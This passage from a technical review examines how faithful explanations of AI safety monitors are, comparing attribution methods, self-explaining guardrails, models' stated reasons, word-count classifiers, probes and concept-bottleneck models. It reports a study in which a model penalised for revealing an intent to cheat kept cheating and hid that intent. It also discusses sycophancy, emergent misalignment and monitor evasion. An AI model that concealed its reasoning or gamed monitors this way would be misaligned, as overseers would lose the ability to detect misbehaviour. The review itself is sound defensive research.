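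| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Plain gradients were the most biased, and on ModernBERT they strongly favoured the first symbol of a text. Some of this bias may come from the networks, since a network trained on noise can still react slightly more to one position than another. But the methods disagreed about the same networks, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. Kamp and colleagues found that the method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased, so a reviewer has some reason to distrust an outlier.

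Two standard tests of faithfulness did not expose the problem. They measure how much the prediction changes when someone removes the top-ranked words, or everything except those words. All the methods scored about zero because no words in these texts had much effect on the networks' predictions. An attribution method always ranks some word first, even when no word matters, so a reviewer should check that deleting a highlighted word changes the monitor's score.

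The biases were mostly smaller on a real task. Kamp and colleagues trained the same models to recognise statements about cause and effect, which they did almost perfectly. Each test text had three sentences, and the team tested every order of these sentences to see whether the explanations favoured a position. For ModernBERT, on texts with causal statements, the bias ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with SHAP. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because there were three positions instead of twenty, but they suggest that the methods are less biased when the network has learned something clear. In texts without causal statements, the methods more often picked out punctuation and words like "the". This matters when a monitor misses something, because the reviewer wants to know why the network found nothing wrong.

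*Beyond Accuracy* compares explanations of a working toxicity classifier, a version of RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) fine-tuned on comments from news sites. In a test on 4,000 comments, the classifier flagged 118 harmless ones and missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones. SHAP tended to attribute its predictions to a few explicit words, and in false alarms often highlighted a single insulting or political term. Integrated gradients distributed the attribution across more words. For one harmless comment, the words it ranked highest included "away", "war" and "to".

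The classifier may well overreact to certain words. But the researchers examined selected cases and did not measure faithfulness, so they can't say which method described the classifier better. They could have tested for overreaction directly by deleting the suspicious word from each false alarm and running the classifier again.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, did run tests of this kind, and the results are more encouraging. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE, a language model that sends each word through a few of its many sub-networks. The scores should add up to the change in output between a baseline input and the real one, but their sum was off by a median of 47% to 121% of that change, depending on how finely Nguyen divided the path between the two inputs. Much of the error came from abrupt switches between sub-networks along the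 path, which gradients can't capture.

Yet the ranking of words was still useful. For 91% of the predictions Nguyen tested, deleting words in order of their scores changed the output faster than deleting them in random orders. Adding words back in order of their scores beat random orders for 78%. Random order is a weak baseline, but the results show that an explanation can have the wrong numbers and still identify relevant words. The size of the error in the total was only weakly related to how well the ranking did.

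Nguyen also found that the ranking of words in the prompt differed noticeably depending on whether one explained the model's raw score for a word, its probability or the logarithm of that probability. Correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total credit, compared with 25% for the user's question. If a language model used as a monitor writes out some reasoning before its verdict, an attribution for the verdict could therefore point largely to that reasoning, and a reviewer might wrongly conclude that the text under review had little influence.

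### A second output that marks suspicious words

Some developers try to avoid post-hoc methods by training a monitor to produce its own explanations. A recent example is LEG, a safety filter that gives a verdict on a prompt and marks the words that supposedly justify the verdict. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes these explanations as faithful, but the filter's design doesn't guarantee that they are.

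LEG uses a small language model to turn the i-th token of the prompt into a list of numbers, hᵢ. It then combines these lists into a weighted average, with weights αᵢ, and computes two outputs:

verdict score = c + u · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …)

mark for token i = d + t · hᵢ

The lists u and t contain separate learned weights. If someone replaced t with random numbers, LEG would mark different words, but every verdict would stay the same. So the marks play no part in computing the verdict and are a second prediction made from the same internal numbers. The two outputs may well agree, because training adjusts the shared language model for both. But training doesn't guarantee that they agree on an unusual prompt, where a reviewer most needs an explanation.

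The marks also have a different source from the verdicts. To create training labels for the marks, Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe, and then why it was unsafe. If it gave the correct verdict even when the question assumed the wrong one, they kept the words it listed in both answers. LEG therefore learns to mark words that GPT-4o-mini would have listed. One human expert, who labelled 50 prompts from each of three datasets, agreed only moderately with these labels.

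As evidence of faithfulness, Islam and Surdeanu masked the words that LEG had marked most confidently and measured how well it then detected unsafe prompts. With three words masked, the F1 score of the largest version fell from 87.8% to 37.8% on one dataset, but only from 88.0% to 77.7% on another. They did not mask random words for comparison. A more basic problem is that a request to build a bomb is no longer clearly dangerous without the word "bomb", so any sensible filter should be less likely to flag it. Masking words chosen by a person who had never seen LEG would probably produce a similar drop.

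LEG's marks matched the labels much better than those of LIME and SHAP. On the first dataset, LEG had an F1 score of 79.6%, compared with 31.7% for LIME and 45.9% for SHAP. This comparison doesn't measure faithfulness either, because the labels were words chosen by GPT-4o-mini, and LEG had been trained on such labels. If a filter reacts to an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation should highlight that word, which would lower its F1 score.

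The verdict formula itself could have provided a more faithful explanation. Multiplying out the average gives c + α₁(u · h₁) + α₂(u · h₂) + …, an exact sum over positions. But each hᵢ contains information about the surrounding words, so this sum would have the weakness that Brom found in a similar design, where contributions belonged to positions rather than words. LEG's marks can still save reviewers time by directing them to the worst part of a long prompt. Reviewers should treat the marks as a separate assessment of the prompt, not as an explanation of the alarm.

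### The reasons that language models give

A language model can explain its behavior in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of scores. But the model produces these explanations by predicting text, and training can change them without changing the behavior they describe.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model largely stopped stating this intention openly, but it kept cheating and hid its intent. Anyone who judged it by its written reasoning would have been too optimistic. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong optimisation pressure on a model's written reasoning.

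Without such pressure, stated reasons can be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these reasons help an observer predict what a model will do next. They asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and requested an explanation with each answer. Five other language models then predicted the original model's answer to a similar question with up to two details changed, once with the explanation and once without it.

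The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found similar results when they used the models' written reasoning instead of the models' explanations to users.

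A model's own explanation was more useful than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. So the benefit can't come only from general knowledge about heart disease or incomes, and the models seem to have some access to how they reach their own answers.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 7% of cases for the leading models of the time and about 15% for the smallest. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and cited the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on the stated principle would have expected it to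 continue.

In the questions about income, explanations misled observers more often when the person's education or occupation changed, but no more often than usual when sex, race or age did. The misleading explanations were therefore not mainly attempts to hide social bias. The models apparently had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. Larger models gave better explanations only up to a point, after which size made no consistent difference.

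The questions in this study were short, with neatly listed details and no reward for concealment. OpenAI had penalised its model for revealing its intentions, so the two findings are compatible. When a language model is used as a monitor, its stated reasons are probably worth reading as long as nobody trains it to make them look good. Even then, if the 7% figure carried over to monitoring, about 70 of every 1,000 alarms would come with misleading explanations, and their wording may not reveal which ones.

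### How strong the premise is

None of these post-hoc methods guarantees a faithful account of a neural monitor's decision, and looking plausible is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. But several of the methods do better than chance, and the most severe failures came from random networks, meaningless texts or worst-case models. Post-hoc explanations are therefore not worthless, and the evidence supports a weaker premise than the one some advocates of additive monitors rely on.

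A post-hoc explanation can help a reviewer investigate a single alarm even without a guarantee that it reflects what drove the network. The reviewer can use it to pick a suspect phrase, then delete or reword that phrase and run the monitor again. For an answer with 20 sentences, deleting each sentence in turn takes 20 runs. Deleting every pair takes another 190 and would reveal cases where either of two sentences is enough to trigger the alarm. This is practical for occasional alarms, although deleting sentences can leave a text unlike anything in the monitor's training data.

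An auditor who wants to know before deployment how a monitor treats "insulin" in every possible text can't find out this way, because each run covers only one text. An additive monitor's exact contributions do show this. The premise therefore supports additive monitors most where people must approve a rule in advance, and much less where they only have to investigate alarms.

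## How accurate word-based additive monitors are on familiar and on new text

A rule that people can approve in advance is useful only if it also catches harmful text. The easiest rule to approve is a list of words with one weight each. Much of the evidence on such lists comes from research on activation probes, where researchers often train a word-count classifier on the same texts for comparison. If the probe does no better than this classifier, it may have learned only vocabulary. Most of these classifiers apply logistic regression to TF-IDF counts. They usually rescale the counts so that long and short texts are comparable. This makes a word's contribution depend slightly on the rest of the text, but the score is still a weighted sum over words.

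### What separate word scores cannot express

Take a monitor with two yes/no features, and write s(1, 0) for the score of a text that has the first feature but not the second. In an additive model, s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) equals twice the constant plus f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1). The sum s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) contains exactly the same terms, so

s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0)

Suppose the monitor should flag texts that have exactly one of two features, and no others. The scores for each feature alone must reach the threshold t, so they add up to at least 2t. The scores for both features together and for neither must stay below t, so they add up to less than 2t. These two sums are equal in an additive monitor, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

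Negation creates cases like this. The table shows what adding "never" does to two pieces of medical advice.

| | Without "never" | With "never" |
|---|---|---|
| "Take your tablets." | Right | Dangerous |
| "Skip your tablets." | Dangerous | Right |

If the features are "never" and "skip", the dangerous sentences are the two that contain exactly one of them. An additive monitor can get at most three of the four sentences right. A large negative weight on "never" would make it treat "Never skip your tablets" as safe, but also "Never take your tablets". The earlier example about blood sugar had the same structure, with whole sentences as features instead of words.

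Adding a pairwise term for "never" and "skip" solves the problem, and one such term may be enough if a monitor has few features. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) looked for two faults in chat models: complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A response is faulty if the request is risky or the model refuses, but not both. A weighted sum of a risk score and a refusal score had an AUROC of 0.906, and a formula that also multiplied the scores reached 0.976. The plain sum probably did this well because the four combinations of risk and refusal were not equally common.

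Words are harder to pair up because there are so many of them. A vocabulary of n words has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) used 30,302 words, which form about 459 million pairs, and only about 11,300 training texts. Caruana and colleagues chose the ten pairs in their pneumonia model from 1,035 possible ones. Reading the pairs is also impractical, since a text with 100 different words contains 4,950 of them. A developer could include only pairs of neighbouring words, but the monitor would then detect "never skip" but not "never, for any reason, skip".

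Opaque monitors can represent such combinations but often fail to learn them. For *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 sets of four cases, each set combining two rules with two situations. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90 days. The company deletes the data after 30 days in one situation and after 400 in the other. Each rule and each situation therefore appears in one violation and one compliant case.

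A TF-IDF classifier had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on these cases. Several neural safety classifiers, and a language model that had to answer in a single token, did little better, scoring between 0.50 and 0.54. The best probe, trained on cases of this kind, reached 0.670. The only monitor that did well was the same language model when it could reason step by step, which scored 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets. So a developer who replaces a word list with a fast opaque monitor may gain nothing on cases like these.

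### Telling a novelist from GPT-4.1

Single words are enough for some tasks. Suvanto and colleagues cut twelve detective novels, six by Agatha Christie and six by Dorothy L. Sayers, into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words. They told GPT-4.1 to rewrite each excerpt with a different structure but keep the key details and approximate length. To remove obvious clues, they standardised quotation marks and dashes and withheld text length from the classifier.

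A linear classifier with one weight per word labelled 98.1% of the test excerpts correctly. Longer phrases and grammatical features made very little difference. A random forest, the one opaque model in the comparison, had the lowest accuracy, 93.1%, although it can combine words in ways that an additive model can't.

The researchers also showed five pairs of excerpts to 119 people, who had 90 seconds per pair to pick the excerpt that GPT-4.1 had written. They were right 297 times out of 595, or 49.9%. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because it had learned from more than 11,000 labelled excerpts and few of the people were native speakers of English.

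Because the classifier is readable, Suvanto and colleagues could find out why it worked. They examined by hand 190 fairly common words that occurred mainly in one of the two groups. Most reflected GPT-4.1's tendency to replace plain words with a wider range of synonyms. For example, it often replaced the novelists' "said" with "remarked" or "responded", and 14 of the 17 verbs of speaking in the sample counted as signs of machine writing. The researchers estimate from the entropy of the word frequencies that word choice is about 22% more varied in the rewritten texts. A reader would hardly notice any one substitution, but even a short excerpt contains enough of them for their weights to add up.

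Other clues have more to do with when and where the novels were written. The novelists spelled "today" as "to-day", and GPT-4.1 tended to use American expressions. The word "exited", which was rare in books before about 1960, occurs 61 times in the rewritten training excerpts and never in the original excerpts. Such words separate British prose of the 1920s and 1930s from modern prose, whether a person or a model wrote it, so the classifier might mistake a new detective story by a human novelist for machine writing. This problem is visible in the classifier's weights but not in its accuracy of 98.1%.

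The study covers one genre, two authors and one rewriting model, and asking the model to change the structure may itself have encouraged it to use synonyms. Preliminary experiments suggest that machine-written text remains easy to detect when the model writes from an outline or continues a sample, but the researchers say this needs more work. An editor checking a few manuscripts could tolerate a 2% error rate, but a monitor looking for rare harms would raise far too many false alarms at that rate.

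The classifier relies on many words rather than a few telltale ones. When Suvanto and colleagues set the weights of 100 common, strongly weighted words to zero, accuracy fell from 98% to about 88%, which is roughly six times as many errors but still far better than guessing. A published word list could help people avoid detection, but the researchers argue that many small cues are harder to remove than one or two large ones.

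### Tasks that wording largely settles

Word counts also detect some kinds of bad behaviour in chat models well. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In each test conversation, the user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, the assistant disagreed, and the user objected with a stock phrase such as "No, that's not right." Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B then wrote the assistant's next reply, and GPT-5 judged whether the assistant had given in. The table compares the AUROC of TF-IDF classifiers on the text of the replies with that of activation probes.

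| Model and subject | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, factual claims | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama, factual claims | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Some of Gemma's sycophantic replies are very easy to recognise, such as one that begins, "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" The researchers balanced the average length of the conversations, so length can't explain the results. But they also used a language model to cut each reply down to the part that stated the assistant's position, and they counted a reply as sycophantic only if it explicitly agreed with the user. Word counts would probably do worse on full replies, which contain more irrelevant words, and on replies that flatter the user less openly.

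Lee and Kondor compared probes with a TF-IDF classifier that used single words and two-word phrases on four tasks. They trained the probes on one Qwen model and transferred them to a smaller one without any labels for the smaller model. Besides the ordinary test, they ran two harder ones. The first excluded every test text that contained any of the 50 words most useful to the TF-IDF classifier. The second used harmful and harmless texts selected to have similar vocabularies. The table shows AUROC.

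| Task | Classifier | Ordinary test | Without 50 giveaway words | Similar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Word counts | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaking | Word counts | 0.982 | – | 0.828 |
| | Probe | 0.934 | – | 0.778 |
| Moderation | Word counts | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |
| Sentiment | Word counts | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
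| | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |

On the ordinary test, word counts did better than the probe at detecting jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and slightly better on the moderation task. Jailbreaking has no score in the fourth column because every jailbreaking prompt contained at least one of the 50 giveaway words, so none were left to test.

The gap is widest for sentiment. In a separate run, the word-count classifier scored 0.83 on the ordinary test, against 0.97 for the probe. Lee and Kondor attribute the gap to the fact that sentiment depends on how words combine, as in "not bad" or in sarcasm. The classifier also counts two-word phrases, including "not bad", but many are too rare for it to learn a reliable weight.

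The test without giveaway words is somewhat unfair to word counts, because it removes the words that the classifier relied on most while leaving all of the probe's best cues in place. The test with similar vocabularies is more balanced. On toxicity, scores in that test fell by 0.20 for word counts and 0.10 for the probe, which suggests that both relied on vocabulary, but word counts more so.

Word counts can also score well because of how people build test sets. If a writer first decides that a case is a violation and then describes it, the description will probably contain words that reveal the decision. Sadhu and colleagues examined seven public benchmarks for compliance monitors and judged that four could not show whether a monitor uses the rule it is supposed to enforce, because word counts alone scored about 0.90 or higher. On one of them, word counts reached 0.982 and the team's own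 probe only 0.784. A developer can't conclude from such a benchmark that a word list will work on real traffic, or that an opaque monitor has learned anything deeper than which words to look for.

### Tasks where safe and harmful texts share their words

The benchmark XSTest avoids giveaway words by using the same alarming words in safe and unsafe prompts. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts to compare text classifiers with probes on four language models.

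A classifier based on single words had an AUROC of 0.679, and adding pairs of neighbouring words raised this only to 0.680. The best text classifier, which counted short sequences of letters, reached 0.728. The four probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931.

Part of this gap probably comes from the small training set. Tsatsos always tested on a type of prompt missing from the training set, which left about 400 prompts for training. If none of them mentioned Python, a word-count classifier had no weight for the word that makes the first question harmless, whereas a probe could use what the language model had already learned.

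Word counts also work poorly for catching unsafe texts that another monitor has missed. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes probes that use a safety classifier's internal state to predict when it has wrongly passed an unsafe text. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, these probes caught 29% to 81% of the missed texts. TF-IDF classifiers built for the same purpose caught 7% to 56%, and trailed the probes by at least 21.6 percentage points in every combination. The safety classifier had probably already caught most of the texts with obvious wording, leaving those whose harm is hard to recognise from single words. A word list may therefore be a poor second check on an opaque monitor, even if it works well as a first check.

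### When the text holds no clue

Sometimes a neural network does no better than word counts because the text contains almost no information about what the monitor has to predict. An August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *bert is only very slightly better than regex as a cot monitor*, describes an experiment with a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to give bad medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave on other subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The experiment collected six answers from this model to each of a set of legal and security questions, and kept the questions that had produced both good and bad answers.

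The author then trained classifiers to predict, from the model's written reasoning alone, whether the answer that followed would be bad. The classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.591, and the neural network ModernBERT had 0.599.

Even these low scores came mostly from the topic. As a control, the author shuffled the good and bad labels among the answers to each question. After shuffling, the reasoning in an answer can't predict its label, but the topic still can, because some questions produce more bad answers than others. A classifier trained on the shuffled labels scored 0.569. The reasoning itself therefore added only about 0.02 for word counts and 0.03 for ModernBERT. The author also trained a version of ModernBERT to find only what the word counts had missed, and it scored 0.501, about the same as guessing.

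ModernBERT is small, and a stronger language model might have caught faulty reasoning that it missed. The experiment also covers only one misbehaving model. The answers may be easier to judge than the reasoning. In a preliminary check on 40 pairs of good and bad answers from an existing dataset, the original Qwen3-32B, without the bad medical training, judged every pair correctly. So if a monitor performs near chance, its developer may gain more by having it score a different text than by replacing the word list with a neural network.

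### How topic can pass for harm

The shuffling experiment shows how a monitor can appear to detect harm when it has only learned which subjects harm tends to occur in. If questions about painkillers often lead to bad answers, the word "painkiller" gets a positive weight. The monitor then scores better than chance on similar data, even if it can't distinguish good answers about painkillers from bad ones. In use, it would flag harmless answers on risky subjects and miss bad answers on safe ones.

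The tone of a text can mislead a monitor in a similar way. In one of the datasets that Sadhu and colleagues studied, each case gives a rule and describes what an organisation did. Nobody can tell whether an organisation broke a rule without knowing the rule, yet the AUROC of word counts rose from 0.896 to 0.931 when they deleted the rules. The wording of the descriptions was enough to suggest which cases were violations. Even a probe trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones reached 0.914 on these cases, presumably because people describe violations in negative terms.

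Activation probes share this weakness. Deleting the rule barely changed the score of Sadhu and colleagues' own probe, which stayed at about 0.95. An additive monitor at least shows the weight it gives to "painkiller", so a reader can notice that the word indicates a topic rather than harm. But when many words each reveal a little about the topic or tone, no single weight looks wrong to the reader.

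Researchers can test for the problem instead of relying on readers to spot it. They can shuffle labels within each topic to measure how much the topic alone predicts, or keep the topic fixed and change only what makes a text harmful. *ObserverBench* (2026), a set of tests for methods that use a model's internal state, dropped a planned task of telling dangerous help from harmless discussion of the same security topics. A TF-IDF classifier had solved the task, even on a group of topics it had not trained on. A later study by the same team kept the requested action the same and varied only whether the user had authorisation for it.

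### Why accuracy falls on new text

A word-based monitor can fail on new text in two ways. Some of its weights may reflect coincidences in the training data, like the fiction detector's weight for "exited". Some words in the new text may also have no weight because they never occurred in training. Aug-GAM reduces the second problem by giving similar weights to phrases with similar meanings, but it doesn't remove the first.

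In their study of high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues tried several simple word-count classifiers on their synthetic training data, then ran the best one on datasets from other sources. It did far worse than their probe. But they had removed training examples with giveaway words, which took away the patterns that a word list could have learned most easily.

Tsatsos trained classifiers on XSTest and tested them on another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the task was to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound alarming. The best text classifier's score fell from 0.728 to 0.640. The probes' scores fell further, from 0.878–0.931 to 0.669–0.840, so the weakest probe was hardly better than the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts. Tsatsos also cites a study by Wang and colleagues (2026), in which classifiers based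 on word counts matched probes at detecting malicious prompts, and both failed on new data.

Probes can fail even when the new task seems closely related to the old one. Baez and colleagues trained a probe on Llama's replies to factual claims and tested it on replies to opinions. Its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.92 for a probe trained on replies to opinions. They did not run the same test on word counts.

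In the broadest comparison on new data, Sadhu and colleagues compared word counts with a probe on eleven datasets about safety and regulation, testing on each dataset after training on the other ten. Both methods had an average AUROC of 0.728. Word counts did better on six datasets and the probe on five, often by a wide margin. On questions about legal ethics and practice, word counts scored 0.865 and the probe 0.549. On descriptions of regulatory violations, word counts scored 0.523 and the probe 0.783. The probe was very simple and used a model with only a billion parameters, so this result doesn't show that word counts match the best opaque monitors. A developer also could not have predicted from the averages which method would work on a particular dataset.

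A developer can retrain a word-based monitor when a new kind of harm appears, but it may need many labelled examples. In Lee and Kondor's tests, word-count classifiers trained on 25 labelled texts had an AUROC of 0.668 on toxicity and 0.542 on sentiment. With 500 texts, about 38 of them toxic in the toxicity test, the scores rose to 0.836 and 0.710. Jailbreaking was easier to learn because its vocabulary is distinctive, and the AUROC was 0.842 with only 25 texts.

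People can make up for some of this lack of data by choosing the words themselves. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports tests of whether classifiers can tell if a moral question is about following rules or consequences. After the researchers rewrote the questions to remove wording typical of the training data, a probe scored 0.594, which was 0.156 higher than the better of the classifiers that had learned word statistics from that data. But a keyword list the researchers wrote by hand scored 0.750. The rewritten questions still contained words that indicated their type, because a question has to make its meaning clear somehow. The word-statistics classifiers had not learned to use those words, but people who understood the task could list them without training examples.

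## Whether named concepts and learned features mean what their labels say

A keyword list misses rewordings, but it is clear what its features measure, because a word either occurs in a text or it doesn't. A monitor could instead add up scores for ideas, such as "tells the reader to take more medicine", and use a neural network to estimate how strongly each idea is present. The addition is still exact, but a reviewer has to trust that each score measures the idea in its label.

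### Concepts written by ChatGPT

In a concept bottleneck, a network first turns the text into scores for named concepts, and a simple final layer predicts the class from those scores alone. Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, built an early version for text, called CB-LLM. They asked ChatGPT to list typical features of each class, such as positive and negative film reviews, and got 208 concepts for one set of reviews. A sentence-embedding model scored how similar each text was to each concept. The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa to reproduce these scores, with one output per concept, and fitted a linear layer that adds up the weighted scores for each class. They set negative scores to zero, because a negative score could mean either that a concept is absent or that the text expresses its opposite.

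On four datasets, this model was 0.9 to 4.9 percentage points less accurate than a RoBERTa classifier with ordinary fine-tuning. After automatic concept correction, it was slightly more accurate than RoBERTa on three datasets and 0.2 points less accurate on the fourth.

However, the correction uses the true class of each training text, and sets a concept's target score to zero if ChatGPT listed that concept under a different class. If "strong acting" is listed under positive reviews, a negative review that praises the acting gets a target of zero, while a positive review that does so keeps its score. The network therefore learns something closer to "strong acting, in a review that is positive overall". The concept score now contains part of the answer, which makes the text easier for the final layer to classify, but the label no longer describes the score. The correction may also remove real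 mistakes by the embedding model, as Sun and colleagues intended, but some of the accuracy it recovers may come from making the labels less true.

### A language model that adds up concepts

Madsen and colleagues built a concept bottleneck into the language model itself. For each word that Steerling-8B has to predict, it computes an internal state h, which is a list of numbers, and splits it into three parts:

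h = (k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …) + (u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …) + ε

K₁ is a learned direction for the first named concept, and k₁ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly that concept is present. The second bracket has the same form, but the model learns its concepts during training without labels. The residual ε is the rest of h. The model's score for a candidate word y is h · W_y, where W_y is a list of weights for that word. This score is the sum of one contribution per concept, such as k₁(K₁ · W_y), and a residual contribution, ε · W_y.

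Because ε is the remainder, the three parts would add up to exactly h even if the concept directions were random. Madsen and colleagues therefore add two conditions about meaning. Each label must accurately describe what its variable encodes, and the concepts must together account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction, with the residual reported. They write that the sum would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if the residual accounted for most of the prediction. Their definition doesn't set the minimum fraction.

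They measure the concepts' share of a prediction as

(|named| + |unlabelled|) / (|named| + |unlabelled| + |residual|)

where each term is the total contribution from that part. The average share was 0.876 before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to answer requests, and 0.893 afterwards. These figures, like the other results for Steerling-8B, are the developer's own measurements.

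The share of 0.89 counts both the model's 33,732 named concepts and about three times as many unlabelled ones, so a reader may not be able to name 89% of what drove the prediction. If the named concepts contributed 1, the unlabelled ones 7 and the residual 1, the share would be 8/9, or 0.89, but only a ninth of the total would have a label. The share can also hide cancellation because it is calculated from absolute values. With +5 from named concepts, −5 from unlabelled ones and +1 from the residual, the share is 0.91, although the final score equals the residual.

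Removing the residual would raise the share to 1 by definition, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it. They shortened the sum by letting at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to any one word.

### How well the names fit

To produce the named concepts, a language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages, a clustering program grouped similar tags, and the language model named each group. A language model can invent a plausible name for a meaningless group, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people.

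The researchers sampled 100 concepts and listed the words that occurred unusually often in passages with each one. Nine people who saw only these words found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average rating |
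|---|---|
| The language model | 3.98 |
| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a subject catalogue | 2.08 |

In this small sample, the names usually described the words well. But the words came from passages that the annotation system had labelled, not from anything inside Steerling-8B, so a variable could have a sensible name and still respond to something else.

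The evidence about the variables themselves is weaker. Madsen and colleagues took a sample of concepts, found the words whose scores each concept's direction raises most, and had a language model rate how well those words matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.81 out of 5 after instruction tuning. This indicates which words a concept promotes, but a monitor that used the activations as features would depend on which texts activate the concept, which this test doesn't measure.

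They also report an average cross-entropy error of 0.002, where 0 is perfect, between the activations and the annotation system's labels. The error is small mainly because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. The annotation system assigned about eight concepts to each test passage. By a rough calculation, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have an error of about 0.002.

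### What the concept layer costs

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks before instruction tuning. Six older open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

These comparisons can't show how much the concept layer itself reduces performance, because the models also differ in training data and compute. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained series of smaller models with and without the layer on the same data. They found that the layer reduced performance by a small, fixed amount, with no sign that the penalty grew with compute. The layer made up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so it is plausible that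 the relative penalty shrinks as models grow. Still, the estimate for the full-size model is an extrapolation from much smaller ones.

### When a concept carries more than its label

Concept leakage occurs when a concept variable carries information that its label doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The variable's contribution still correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable, so checking the arithmetic can't reveal the leakage.

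Suppose a monitor for threats subtracts the value of a variable labeled "sports" from its score, because phrases like "we will destroy you" are usually harmless in sports reports. In this invented example, the variable is 0.9 for a report on a men's match and 0.4 for an otherwise identical report on a women's match.

| | Men's match | Women's match |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and other features | +0.7 | +0.7 |
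| "Sports" | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Total | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Probability | 0.45 | 0.57 |

At a threshold of 0.5, only the report on the women's match sets off the alarm. A reviewer would conclude that this report was less clearly about sport. An auditor checking whether the monitor uses gender would find no gender feature and might approve the monitor. A word-based monitor can also treat the two reports differently, for instance through its weight on "her", but the auditor could see that weight.

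Leakage arises because training rewards accurate predictions. If gender helps to predict the next word and no named concept covers it, the network can lower its error by encoding gender in small variations in its score for "sports". One defence is to feed the correct concept labels into the final layer during training instead of the network's own concept scores, so that encoding extra information in the scores doesn't improve predictions. Steerling-8B's training began this way, but the developers gradually phased out the correct labels because they aren't available when the model is in use. By the end of the stage before instruction tuning, the model relied entirely on its own scores.

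A second defence penalises overlap between the named and the unlabelled concepts. The overlap fell from 1.9 to 1.5 in the stage before instruction tuning, then rose to 2.9 during instruction tuning. The penalty mainly prevents the two groups from duplicating each other, so it might not detect information about gender in the "sports" concept if the unlabelled concepts contained none.

A developer can test for a particular leak by changing only the suspected information, for example by swapping the men's names in a match report for women's. If the "sports" score changes, it encodes more than sport. However, the developer has to suspect that gender is leaking before running this test.

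Other tests show that a classifier uses a concept, but not that the concept's label is right. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attached small modules to several layers of a network that learned concepts without any labels. They then named the concepts using typical phrases and a language model. They warn that such names can sound plausible even when the evidence for them is weak.

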